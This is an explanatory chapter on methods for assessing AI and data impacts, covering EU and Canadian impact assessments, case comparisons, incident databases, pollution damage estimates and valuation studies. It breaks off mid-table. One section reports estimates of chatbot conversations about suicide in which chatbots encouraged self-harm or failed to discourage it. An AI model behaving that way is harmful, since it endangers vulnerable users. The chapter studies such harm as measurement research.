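The European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system before first using it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. It also covers any organisation that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private company that uses AI to screen job applicants is exempt unless it provides a public service.

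The fundamental rights impact assessment must describe

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation reports the results to a supervisory authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change. Benefits are not on the list, so a completed assessment cannot by itself show whether a system does more good than harm.

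Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed it to 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the stated reason was that technical standards and certification bodies were not ready. Systems already in service by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system for years without assessing it.

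The amendment also lets organisations reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that European privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. This saves work, but an assessment of data processing may include little about how staff act on a score.

Canada's federal government has a numerical version, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019). Officials answer questions about the project, the algorithm, the type of decision, its likely impact and the data. The answers earn points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum is the raw impact score. Other questions give mitigation points for precautions such as consulting stakeholders and testing data for bias. The rule is

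final score = raw score, if mitigation is below 80% of its maximum

final score = 0.85 × raw score, if mitigation is 80% or more

Scores up to 25% put a system at level I, up to 50% at level II, up to 75% at level III and anything higher at level IV. The level determines which safeguards apply. At levels III and IV, for example, a human must make the final decision.

A system with a raw score of 58% and 79% of the mitigation points stays at level III. One more percentage point of mitigation cuts its score to 49.3%, which is level II, and removes the requirement for a human decision. Because the points are added together, a serious answer about irreversible harm can also be offset by mild answers about the project or its data. The advantage of the rule is that anyone can check the arithmetic, and departments have to publish their results.

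There is little evidence on how well organisations carry out such assessments. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 38 interviews in five countries with suppliers, users and experts in sensitive areas such as asylum, education and policing (Agence Europe, *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*). FRA (2025) found that many people who develop, sell or use high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically, and that few are aware of the full range of rights involved. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises the findings for a journal of European criminal law. Because the interviews took place before Article 27 applied to anyone, they are evidence of how prepared organisations were rather than of how well the new duty works.

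Better forms may help assessors identify a deployment's effects. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), participants judged that a redesigned report covered a system's impacts more broadly than the form it was compared with. An assessment made with a broader form could still predict the wrong effects, and testing that would require returning to completed assessments a few years later to compare them with what happened.

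### Do recorded impacts stand in for harms?

Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2021) argue in *Assembling Accountability* that an "impact" is something assessors construct so that they can measure it and hold someone responsible for it. A harm is what a person suffers. When the two differ, an organisation can manage its recorded impacts well while the harm continues. In the council's case, the recorded impact might be the average number of days a payment is stopped. Cutting that average from 40 to 30 would improve the recorded impact without helping a family evicted on day 25 of a stoppage.

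The methods above lend considerable support to this criticism. Only two of the six items in Article 27 concern who may be harmed and how, while the other four describe the system's use or the organisation's procedures. Organisations also need not consult the people affected. The law's preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says only that they "could involve" representatives of those groups. In Canada, documented precautions can lower a score before anyone knows whether they work.

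The clearest example is ECHO, in which Tantalaki and colleagues left out "social system" harms, such as entrenched inequality and environmental damage, because these diffuse harms are hard to trace to particular design decisions. That was reasonable for their experiment, but if regulators did the same, they could overlook a harm because it was spread across so many people.

The usual reply is that nobody can regulate suffering directly, so authorities need a stand-in that they can define in advance, compare between cases and check. Without one, an organisation could dispute every claim of harm individually, which would favour the side with more lawyers. Moss and colleagues would keep impact assessment but want affected communities to help decide what counts as an impact, so that the measures stay closer to the harms.

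The reply justifies using proxies, but not settling for those already in the files. The council could match stopped payments against court records of evictions, which would take more work than counting days but would be much closer to what families suffer. Assessors can find such measures through consultation. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, covers Article 27 and bases its five phases on human rights standards instead of on the data an organisation happens to hold. Some harms will still leave no record. If eligible people stop claiming because they fear an accusation, the council's files will show only fewer claims, and someone will have to find those people and ask them why.

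## Comparing many case studies: horizontal analysis

A study of one deployment can show that a system for checking benefit claims harmed claimants, but not whether similar systems elsewhere do the same. Horizontal analysis compares a set of case studies on the same list of effects, to see which effects recur and which are specific to one sector. Any gaps in the individual studies carry over, so a harm that all of them missed will appear not to occur.

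### How BYTE compared six sectors

The BYTE project used the following steps, as Cuquet and colleagues describe them.

1. The researchers listed 73 effects that the use of data might have, and sorted them by topic and by whether they involved citizens, companies or public bodies.
2. They studied one case in each of six sectors: social media data in disaster relief, a European catalogue of cultural collections, oil and gas production off Norway, a global portal for Earth observation data, genetic research at a public health organisation, and smart cities.
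3. Between November 2014 and June 2015 they held 39 interviews with data experts, each lasting 30 to 90 minutes. They covered the same topics each time, let people speak freely and sent each interviewee the write-up. They also held six focus groups with more than 50 experts in total.
4. They coded the transcripts by picking out specific statements, sorting them into topics and labelling them.
5. They compared how the six cases collected, stored and used data, and then which effects appeared in several cases. At this stage they reduced the 73 effects to 18.

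Comparing the data practices mattered because people use the term "big data" loosely. Cuquet, Fensel and Bigagli (2017), in *A European research roadmap for optimizing societal impact of big data*, report that in the environment case big data meant a gradual change in existing work rather than a major shift.

| Area | Effect | Disaster relief | Culture | Oil and gas | Environment | Healthcare | Smart cities |
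|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Improved efficiency | + | | + | + | + | + |
| | Innovation | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| | Changing business models | − | ± | ± | ± | | ± |
| | Employment | | | + | + | | ± |
| | Reliance on public funding | − | − | | − | − | − |
| Social and ethical | Social effects of efficiency and innovation | ± | + | + | ± | ± | + |
| | Better awareness and decisions | + | | | + | + | + |
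| | Participation | + | + | | + | | + |
| | Equality | − | | | − | | − |
| | Discrimination | − | | | − | − | |
| | Trust | ± | | − | − | ± | ± |
| Legal | Privacy | − | − | | − | − | − |
| | Intellectual property | − | − | | − | − | |
| | Liability and accountability | − | | − | − | − | − |
| Political | Tension between private firms and public or non-profit bodies | − | − | | − | | − |
| | Loss of control to actors abroad | − | − | − | | | − |
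| | Better political decisions and wider participation | | | | + | + | + |
| | Political abuse and surveillance | − | | | − | | |

*A plus marks a positive effect, a minus a negative one and ± both. An empty cell means that the researchers recorded neither.*

### What the table can and cannot tell

The effects on innovation are positive in all six sectors. The effects on privacy are negative in every sector except oil and gas, where the data is mostly about rock and equipment. Discrimination is a negative externality in disaster relief, environment and healthcare. A government setting priorities could reasonably conclude that privacy needs attention in almost every sector.

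Differences between sectors are harder to interpret because each sector has only one case. The energy case was about oil production. A case about smart electricity meters, which can reveal when a family is at home, would probably have shown a privacy problem in energy too.

Adding up the signs would be a mistake because the totals depend on how the researchers divided the rows. The table has 38 pluses and 49 minuses, counting each ± as one of each. Three rows about efficiency and innovation contain 17 of the pluses. Merging them into one row would leave six, and the total number of pluses would fall to 27 with no change in any of the cases.

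A sign also doesn't show how large an effect is or how many people it reaches. *Big data for good*, by Cuquet and colleagues, includes safer disaster relief, better diagnosis and wider access to cultural collections in the social row for efficiency and innovation, so saving lives in a disaster gets the same plus as making a museum's collection easier to search.

The table also does not give probabilities, because it combines existing effects with possible future ones. The discrimination entries for disaster relief and healthcare are risks that experts foresaw, such as insurers treating people differently because of their genes, rather than documented cases.

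Two case studies can both be counted as "privacy negative" for opposite reasons, and the shared label makes them look like the same problem. In disaster relief, the problem is that vulnerable people may be exposed. In the culture case, it is mainly that data protection law gets in the way of reuse, which is a problem for the organisation and possibly a protection for everyone else.

The table omits some positive findings. Its rows for privacy and discrimination contain only minuses, although Cuquet and colleagues describe growing care over privacy among practitioners in three of the cases as an unexpected benefit, and note that analysts can use data to detect discrimination.

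The experts the project consulted were seldom the people affected. For the environment case, the researchers interviewed six senior data scientists and IT engineers and held a focus group with 11 experts from universities and industry. A later workshop to validate the project's research plans had 26 participants: 11 academics, eight people from small companies, three from large companies, three from public organisations and one from a certification body. These experts could explain how data moved between organisations, but few could have spoken from experience about being refused insurance.

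The project's purpose also influenced what counted as harm. BYTE aimed to help European science and industry win a larger share of the big data market by 2020. From that point of view, losing control to companies abroad is a harm, though a foreign company that wins the business would count it as a gain.

### Why the same harms recur

In BYTE's second stage, researchers examined why similar problems appeared in work as different as running a cultural catalogue and responding to disasters. Cuquet and colleagues argue that the common cause is an increase in interactions between people and organisations. Because combining data adds value, organisations have a reason to keep collecting it. For example, a manufacturer that once only sold a machine now monitors its sensors for years to tell the buyer when the machine needs maintenance.

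These continuous flows make everyone more visible, so individuals lose privacy and companies may expose their trade secrets. Combining more sources also makes it easier to identify people in anonymised records. It can spread discrimination from one dataset to decisions made elsewhere, and makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a decision.

Existing rules work badly because many of them deal with one transaction at a time. If a request for consent takes two minutes to read, one request a week takes less than two hours a year, but 20 a day would take 243 hours. People who receive that many may agree without reading or refuse to take part, and Cuquet and colleagues regard refusal as a rational way to reduce uncertainty. They therefore favour collective rules over individual consent.

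This explanation accounts well for the cluster of minuses in the legal rows but fits healthcare less well. The genetics organisation reused its data little or not at all, yet it still had a privacy problem because a genome is hard to anonymise. The sensitivity of the data seems to matter more there than the number of interactions.

The explanation also comes from the same cases it explains, so they cannot be used to test it. A test would need new cases, including some with many interactions but harmless data and others with few interactions but sensitive data.

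### Scores from text: the LeMO project

LeMO, a later European project on data in transport, tried to turn a horizontal analysis into scores. *Horizontal Analysis and Socio-Economic Impacts* (Hong, Akerkar and colleagues, 2020) lists 243 items collected from the literature and case studies. It classes 129 as barriers or limitations and 114 as opportunities or interventions, and groups all the items into about 62 issues, such as privacy and open data. Each item has a description, averaging 44 words.

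Software sorted the descriptions into topics according to the words they used. The researchers counted a link between two issues whenever their items shared a topic, and adjusted for the number of items in each issue. They then added the links that experts had identified, counting each of these twice, and rescaled the totals to run from 1 to 5:

score = 1 + 4 × (links − fewest links) / (most links − fewest links)

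They called the result "severity" for barriers and "intensity" for opportunities, assuming that an issue with more links is more serious. But the formula leaves out how much damage a barrier does and to whom. "Inaccurate results" has the highest severity, 5.00, while social discrimination gets 1.74 and surveillance 1.60. Among the opportunities, "value creation" has the lowest possible intensity, 1.00, although Hong and colleagues identify it as the motive for industry and the public sector to use big data.

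The scores also change greatly depending on which links count. Public and private policy scores 1.86 as a barrier if only links within its own area count, and 5.00 if only links to other areas count. For inaccurate results, the same change lowers the score from 5.00 to 2.57. Hong and colleagues publish the scores without discussing them so that readers are free to interpret them. They draw their main conclusions from reading the items side by side.

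A barrier is anything that hinders the use of big data, including strict privacy rules that may protect passengers. The opportunities include remedies, such as relying on outside watchdogs. The totals of 129 barriers and 114 opportunities therefore do not show that data in transport does slightly more harm than good.

How often people mention an effect can measure how common it is only if the researchers randomly sample everyone the system might affect and those people recognise the effect. Suppose 90 of 100 randomly chosen passengers mention better timetables and one mentions being wrongfully arrested after a camera misidentified him. These figures help estimate how many passengers each effect reaches, but the researchers would still have to assess separately how bad the arrest was.

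Several mentions of an effect can also strengthen the evidence that it exists, if the sources are independent. Ten reports that repeat the same newspaper article count as one piece of evidence.

### Comparing reports of AI incidents

Incident databases offer a different starting point because they collect reports of harm that has already happened. The main public ones are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Editors select the incidents in the first two, while the OECD's system groups news reports automatically.

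In November 2026, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues) merged the three into a set of 9,001 incidents from 2016 onwards. It removed duplicates and counted each harmful event or continuing episode once, together with any lawsuits that followed. Without this rule, an accident that led to three court hearings could count as four incidents.

Even cleaned records have gaps, because the databases rely on media coverage. They miss unreported harm and over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a reportable event. None of its incident records includes a child's own account. One product can also generate many incidents, so the total is not a count of separate failures.

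Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger.

Companies' own reports would be a worse source. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

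To check that this gap was not a coincidence, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents 1,000 times. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 29% of the harms to society, but they actually did so for 1%.

The breadth of the categories also affected the results, as it did in BYTE. With 24 types of risk, half the incidents were of a type the company never disclosed, compared with 42% when there were seven broader types.

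### Why a rising count may hide a falling risk

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together. In symbols,

recorded harms = exposure × harm rate × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the number of occasions on which harm could occur, and the harm rate is the share of those occasions on which it does. A count of reported cases can double because twice as many people use a system, because the system has become twice as dangerous, or because journalists report twice as much of the harm.

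The main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. In this example, a conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate cases of actual harm among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
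| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries rose sixfold in one database and almost tenfold in the other. Total estimated harm rose by about two thirds, but estimated harm per conversation fell by almost half. Someone who saw only the databases could easily conclude that talking to chatbots was becoming more dangerous.

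An entry is also a poor unit for counting. The 12 entries for 2025 included six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three summaries of wider problems. The researchers estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. The 77 OECD entries contained only three separate cases, because many were duplicates or general articles.

The estimates in the last three rows are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and OpenAI measured the failure rates on conversations it had selected as challenging, so the harmful share in ordinary use was probably lower. Mengesha and colleagues assign 59% probability to exposure growing while the harm rate fell, 10% to both rising, and the rest to no clear trend.

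### AI Harmonics: ranking harms without measuring them

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare kinds of harm that nobody can quantify. The method only requires ranking the harms by severity, because people may agree that an injury is worse than a financial loss without agreeing how much worse.

The data came from the AIAAIC Repository, where experts made 816 annotations of incidents in March and April 2024. Each annotation recorded a kind of harm and a group it affected. The researchers ranked nine groups by the severity of harm, from least to most severe: artists and content creators, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public.

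For each kind of harm, they calculated the share of annotations that fell on each group. They then drew a curve with the cumulative share on the horizontal axis and the rank, divided by nine, on the vertical axis. The area under the curve is the harm's score, AIH. With straight lines between the points, the area simplifies to

AIH = (average rank of the affected groups − ½) / number of groups

Vei and colleagues present AIH as a measure of how unevenly harm falls. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85. Physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. The researchers conclude that political and physical harms are the most concentrated and need urgent action.

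This interpretation is wrong. The simplified formula shows that AIH is an average rank, which does not measure how spread out the values are.

| Who suffers the harm | Average rank | AIH |
|---|---|---|
| Artists only | 1 | 0.06 |
| All nine groups equally | 5 | 0.50 |
| Half artists, half the general public | 5 | 0.50 |
| The general public only | 9 | 0.94 |

A high score means only that a harm falls on groups near the top of the list. A harm that falls entirely on artists gets the lowest possible score, even though it is fully concentrated on one group. Political harm scores highest largely because the researchers placed government and the general public near the top.

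Vei and colleagues call their ranking illustrative and let users choose another. They also test swapping neighbouring groups up to five times and find that the order of the harms hardly changes. But reversing a list of nine takes 36 such swaps, so the test covers only mild disagreement about the ranking. A full reversal would turn each score into 1 − AIH, and political harm would drop from first place to last, with a score of 0.15. Someone who thinks that harm to vulnerable people should come first could reasonably want a very different order from the study's.

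The ranking also bases severity on which group was harmed, not on what happened to its members, so a bruise and a death have the same severity if both victims were users. Because the method counts annotations, an incident that several experts annotated can weigh more than one that a single expert annotated.

In another test, the researchers randomly deleted up to 80% of the annotations, and the harms with the highest and lowest scores stayed the same. This suggests that a smaller random sample would have given similar results. The test does not address the bias from harms that never reached the database, because deleting entries at random leaves that bias in place.

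All this work is limited because incident databases have no counterpart for benefits. The databases that Vei and colleagues review record harms, vulnerabilities, attacks or lawsuits. When a driver-assistance system prevents a crash, there is usually no event to report, and often nobody knows that a crash was prevented. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents by replacing something more dangerous. That requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI in each use, which a list of incidents cannot provide.

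### What case surveys and qualitative comparative analysis would add

In a case survey, researchers decide which written case studies qualify, draw up a fixed set of questions and have at least two people independently answer them for every study. The questions can cover how many people an effect reached, how badly it hurt them and whether anyone observed it. "No effect", "not studied" and "unclear" are separate answers, whereas BYTE's table leaves the cell empty for all three.

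A survey can also include many more cases. If BYTE's six cases had been a random sample, finding a privacy problem in five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 36% to over 99%, at 95% confidence. Finding one in 50 of 60 cases would narrow the range to about 71–92%. However, a survey can use only what the original authors wrote down, and they may be more likely to publish striking cases.

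Researchers use qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed in the 1980s, to look for combinations of conditions that lead to an outcome. For example, they might study 20 systems that check benefit claims and record whether each one led to evictions.

| Payment stops before a review | Claimant gets no explanation | Outside supplier | Systems | Systems that led to evictions |
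|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 | 3 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| No | No | No | 4 | 1 |

Of the 13 systems that stopped payments early, 7 led to evictions, as did 7 of the 10 that gave no explanation. All seven systems that did both led to evictions. The supplier made no difference within that group, so the researchers can drop it from the explanation. The combination accounts for seven of the eight systems that led to evictions, and the evictions in the eighth had some other cause.

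A count of how often each condition appears would have missed this. It would also miss a harm with two separate causes, since neither cause would be present in every case. The method still does not prove causation, and its results can change if the researchers use a stricter definition of "no explanation". It also needs more cases as conditions are added, because each new condition doubles the number of possible combinations. Six conditions give 64 combinations, of which six cases like BYTE's could cover at most six.

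The researchers also need systems that caused no evictions. In this example, those systems show that stopping payments early is not enough to cause one. An incident database contains only failures, so anyone applying the method to one would have to find comparable deployments without a reported incident and check whether they were harmless or nobody had reported the harm.

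## Measuring the size of an effect in money

Economists often measure effects in money because it puts harms and benefits as different as early deaths and saved time on one scale. They can trace a physical harm step by step and price the result, ask people what they would pay to gain a benefit or avoid a harm, or estimate how many more people would use something if it were free.

### Damage functions

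A damage function is a series of calculations that estimates the cost of the harm an activity causes. For air pollution from electricity use, the steps are to estimate the emissions, their effect on the air people breathe, the resulting illness or death, and the value of that harm in money. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) applies this method to about 2,800 American data centres.

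The first step is to estimate how much electricity each centre uses in a year:

electricity in MWh = equipment power in MW × overhead ratio × 8,760 hours × load factor

The overhead ratio is the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and other needs. The load factor is the share of capacity in use, which Muller sets at 55%. At that load, a centre with 10 MW of equipment and a ratio of 1.4 would use about 67,000 MWh a year.

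Muller then multiplies each centre's electricity by the average emissions per MWh in its region of the grid. A model called AP4 estimates how these emissions change the concentration of fine particles in every county, including particles that form in the air from other pollutants. The number of early deaths in each age group follows from

extra deaths = population × usual death rate × (1 − e^(−β × change in particles))

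where β expresses how strongly death rates rise with pollution. Suppose a county has a million adults, of whom 1% die each year, and β is 0.006. If data centres raise the particle level by 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre, about three more people die each year.

To turn deaths into money, Muller uses a "value of a statistical life" of $10 million. This measures what people would pay to avoid small risks of death, not the price of a particular person's life. In the example, each resident faces an extra risk of death of three in a million, and the figure implies that each would pay $30 to avoid it. A million residents would together pay $30 million to avoid three expected deaths, or $10 million per death. The value comes partly from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs and partly from surveys, and Muller applies it equally to all ages and incomes.

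Deaths are the only health effect in the calculation, because earlier research attributes most of the damage from air pollution to deaths and Muller wanted to avoid counting both a person's asthma attacks and that person's death.

Carbon dioxide needs a separate calculation because its harm does not depend on who lives nearby. Muller multiplies the tons emitted by the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of all the future damage from one more ton. The main estimate uses $190 per ton.

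### What American data centres cost other people

Using this method, Muller estimates that the data centres used 251 TWh of electricity in 2025, 5% to 6% of American generation, and caused $24.6 billion of damage. Muller also changed one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Greenhouse gases | Air pollution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | $20.0bn | $4.6bn | $24.6bn |
| Centres run at 75% of capacity | $27.3bn | $6.3bn | $33.6bn |
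| Carbon costs $50 a ton | $5.3bn | $4.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Particles are more deadly | $20.0bn | $10.7bn | $30.7bn |

If each early death is valued at $10 million, $4.6 billion of air pollution damage corresponds to roughly 460 early deaths a year. The estimate of total damage depends far more on the price of carbon. Lowering that price from $190 to $50 reduces the estimate by 60%, even though nothing about the data centres has changed.

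The range of about $10 billion to $33 billion understates the real uncertainty. If the centres ran at 75% of capacity and particles were also deadlier, the total would be about $42 billion.

Muller attributes $3.7 billion of the damage to AI, using an International Energy Agency estimate that AI accounts for 15% of data centres' energy use and assuming that its electricity is as polluting as the rest. If AI's share were 30%, the figure would double. Cryptocurrency mining causes about a fifth of the total damage from only 121 sites.

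The damage from AI would equal 2.4% of the extra output if AI raised American GDP by 0.5%, and about 12% if it raised GDP by only 0.1%. The damage looks small beside these possible gains, but the gains are assumptions, whereas the damage is an estimate from data on actual plants. Extra output is also not a net benefit, because producing it takes labour and equipment that people could have used for something else.

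The comparison is incomplete in other ways too. The study covers only pollution from generating electricity, so it leaves out noise and water use, whose local effects can be severe. But the price of electricity may already include some of the damage, because power companies pay for emission permits and Muller does not subtract those payments.

### Why the average is not the marginal cost

Dividing the $24.6 billion in damage by 251 million MWh gives an average of $98 per MWh, close to the $101 in Muller's main table. The average commercial price of electricity was $134 per MWh, so the damage equaled almost three quarters of the price.

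One more MWh can cause more or less damage than the $98 average. Suppose a region gets 60 MWh from a nuclear plant that causes no pollution and 40 MWh from gas plants that cause $100 of damage per MWh. The average damage is $40 per MWh. The nuclear plant already runs at full power, so gas plants would have to supply a new data centre, and the marginal damage would be $100 per MWh.

The marginal cost can also be lower than the average. If the 60 MWh came instead from a coal plant that always ran at full power and caused $200 of damage per MWh, the average would be $160, but an extra MWh would still come from gas and cause $100 of damage. Over several years, the cost of new demand also depends on whether it leads companies to build solar farms or to keep an old coal plant open.

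Muller's method produces an average because it divides each region's emissions by all its generation, clean and dirty. It assumes that data centres are part of the ordinary load, which is met mostly by plants that run around the clock. An average is a reasonable way to divide existing damage among electricity users, because their shares add up to the total. But a decision about a new data centre, or a tax set at the external cost, requires the marginal figure.

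### Willingness to pay and choice experiments

Many effects can't be traced through a chain of physical steps. No instrument measures how much someone minds a shop tracking her phone, so researchers estimate her willingness to pay, the most she would give up to avoid it. They can also estimate her willingness to accept, the least she would take to put up with it. Willingness to accept is often higher, partly because people can't pay more than they have. Differences in income therefore affect the estimates.

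Researchers infer revealed preferences from what people do, such as taking a dangerous job for higher wages, and use surveys to collect stated preferences. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy (2022) notes that surveys and experiments are common where prices do not exist or leave out externalities, and are particularly useful for data that nobody is likely to trade.

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, including price. They might compare a free app that shares their location with one that keeps it private for £2 a month. The researchers then estimate how much each feature affects the choices. In the simplest model,

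appeal of an option = a × privacy − b × price

where privacy is 1 if the app keeps the location private and 0 if it does not. Willingness to pay for privacy is a / b. If privacy adds 0.6 to an option's appeal and each pound takes away 0.2, people would on average pay £3 a month for it.

Compass Lexecon's *The privacy paradox* surveyed German social network users in this way to find out which uses of their data they would accept in return for money or better-targeted advertisements. Comparing two apps is a more familiar task than answering "What is your privacy worth?", but the choices are usually hypothetical, so people may claim to care more about privacy than they would if they had to pay for it.

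Averages can hide strong preferences. Lin (2021) combined an experiment with an economic model to separate people's taste for privacy from their fear of losing money when a firm learns about them. Based on taste alone, people valued the privacy of each demographic detail, such as age, at an average of $0.14 to $2.37. But those with the strongest taste for privacy often valued a detail at more than it was worth to the firm. If such people are rare, a survey of a few hundred may include too few of them to estimate the total value of privacy well.

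An individual's price can also mislead when it depends on what other people do, as Ben's did once Ann had sold her record.

### What users would pay for everyone to leave

Social media raises the same problem in another form. Someone may use an app only because all her friends do, and would then want a large payment to quit while they stayed, even if she wished the app did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 test for this with American college students.

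The students first named the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. A computer would then draw a random offer, and a participant selected for the study would receive it if it was at least as high as her minimum. This gave her a reason to be honest, because naming a higher minimum could not raise the offer but could make her miss one she would have accepted. If she needed $50 but demanded $80, for example, she would miss an offer of $70.

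The researchers then described a larger study that would pay all participating students at the same university to leave the app, and each student again named the least she would accept to leave. Finally, each student decided whether all the participants, including herself, should leave together, and how much she would pay or need to receive for that. Students who did not use the app also answered this last question about those who did.

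| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| User leaves after others are also asked to | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating users leave, according to users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participating users leave, according to non-users | Would pay $65 | Would pay $39 |

The first and third rows are consistent because they use different counterfactuals. Leaving alone means being left out of something that still exists. If everyone leaves, there is nothing to be left out of. In the researchers' model,

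value of using the app = value of the app's existence − value of being left out

The average TikTok user would be $24 better off if the app didn't exist. But while it exists, using it is worth $55 more to her than not using it, so being left out would make her $79 worse off than if there were no app. She uses it to avoid that larger loss.

The choice of counterfactual determines whether the total is a benefit or a loss. Among 100 students, of whom 66 use TikTok, the standard method counts $55 per user, for a total benefit of $3,630. Adding up what all 100 students, including the 34 non-users, would pay to have the app removed gives a loss of $3,794.

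The same calculation shows how much an average can depend on who is in the sample. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), puts the TikTok average at $43 for users and non-users combined. Almost half of that sample did not use TikTok, compared with about a third of the students who started the survey. If the sample is weighted to match those students, the average falls to $38. For Instagram, only 25 non-users took part, so their average of $39 is very rough.

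The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, where being left out should matter much less. The value of everyone's access was lower than the individual value but still large and positive. That makes it unlikely that the students simply disliked technology companies or misunderstood the questions.

Another possible flaw is that the first question did not allow negative answers, since anyone who wants to leave alone can do so for free. As a check, the researchers assigned the lowest possible value, −$210, to everyone who needed no payment. The average for leaving alone was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

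Participation is a more serious problem, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. All the participants were students, and most were women.

The collective deactivation never happened because no university reached the required sign-up of two thirds of its students. Participants had put its chances at about 45% on average, so they had some reason to take the question seriously, but none of them had to act on their answers.

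The figures are for four weeks and are not a reliable guide to the value of the apps over their whole life. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for a collective break, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, 46% would pay for a collective break and 57% would prefer a world without Instagram. The experiment is good evidence that the price an individual puts on an app can have the opposite sign from the app's value to society, but much weaker evidence of what social media costs society in a year.

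The distinction between one person losing an app and everyone losing it also matters when researchers ask what people would use instead. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that the value of other social apps rises more when everyone loses TikTok than when one person does.

### The potential value of public sector data

Governments often want to know what society would gain if more people could use existing data. The UK Government's *Value of Public Sector Data Estimate* (2025) puts the potential value of access to British public sector data at £15–200 billion, based on the £30 billion that public bodies invest in data each year.

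The method compares charging users just enough to cover the cost of producing the data with giving them free access. Suppose a dataset costs £1 million a year and 1,000 firms each pay £1,000 for it. If free access doubles the number of users, the 1,000 new firms value the data at between nothing and £1,000, or £500 on average. The gain from including them is £500,000, half the cost of the dataset.

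The government uses a formula by the economist Rufus Pollock that generalises this example:

gain = 2/5 × F × λ × ε

F is the cost of producing the data. ε is the responsiveness of demand, which is 1 if free access doubles the number of users. λ is a multiplier for benefits to other people, such as the customers of a firm that builds an app with the data. The fraction is two fifths instead of one half because Pollock weights users' gains at 0.8 relative to public money.

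The government estimated F by multiplying the time public employees spend on tasks such as data entry by their pay and adding some contracts. It left out software and servers. Its lower figure assumes no wider benefits and a responsiveness of 1. With F at £30 billion, the formula gives £12 billion, but the published figure is £15 billion, which is the result without the weight of 0.8. To reach £200 billion, λ times ε must be about 17. The government describes both values as highly uncertain, so most of the range reflects guesses about the benefits it wants to measure.

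The formula also leaves out the cost of replacing users' fees with public money, on the grounds that it is relatively small. The cost is relatively small near the top of the range but not near the bottom. If none of the users were public bodies, Pollock's full equation would subtract £6 billion from the £12 billion.

Another difficulty with basing value on cost is that the formula would double the value of the same records if a department needed twice as many staff to produce them. Yet one of the studies in *Value of data research reports 2022* found that a dataset's value depends on who uses it and how. The method also starts from a price that covers the cost of the data, which the digital map described earlier did not have.

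The government calls its estimate conservative, partly because many datasets are currently closed and the formula counts only the gain from making paid data free. But the total also includes benefits that people already receive, and others that nobody will ever receive because access would endanger privacy or national security, so it is not an estimate of what a new policy could add.

### Forecasting the value of smart data schemes

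A smart data scheme lets customers tell a company to share their data with another business, which might use it to find them a cheaper energy tariff. The PSC's *Economic analysis* (2026), which the British government commissioned, starts from particular uses of such data instead of the cost of producing it. It forecasts a net benefit of £26.3 billion from five uses between 2028 and 2043.

| Use | Net benefit | Net benefit without new smart data rules |
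|---|---|---|
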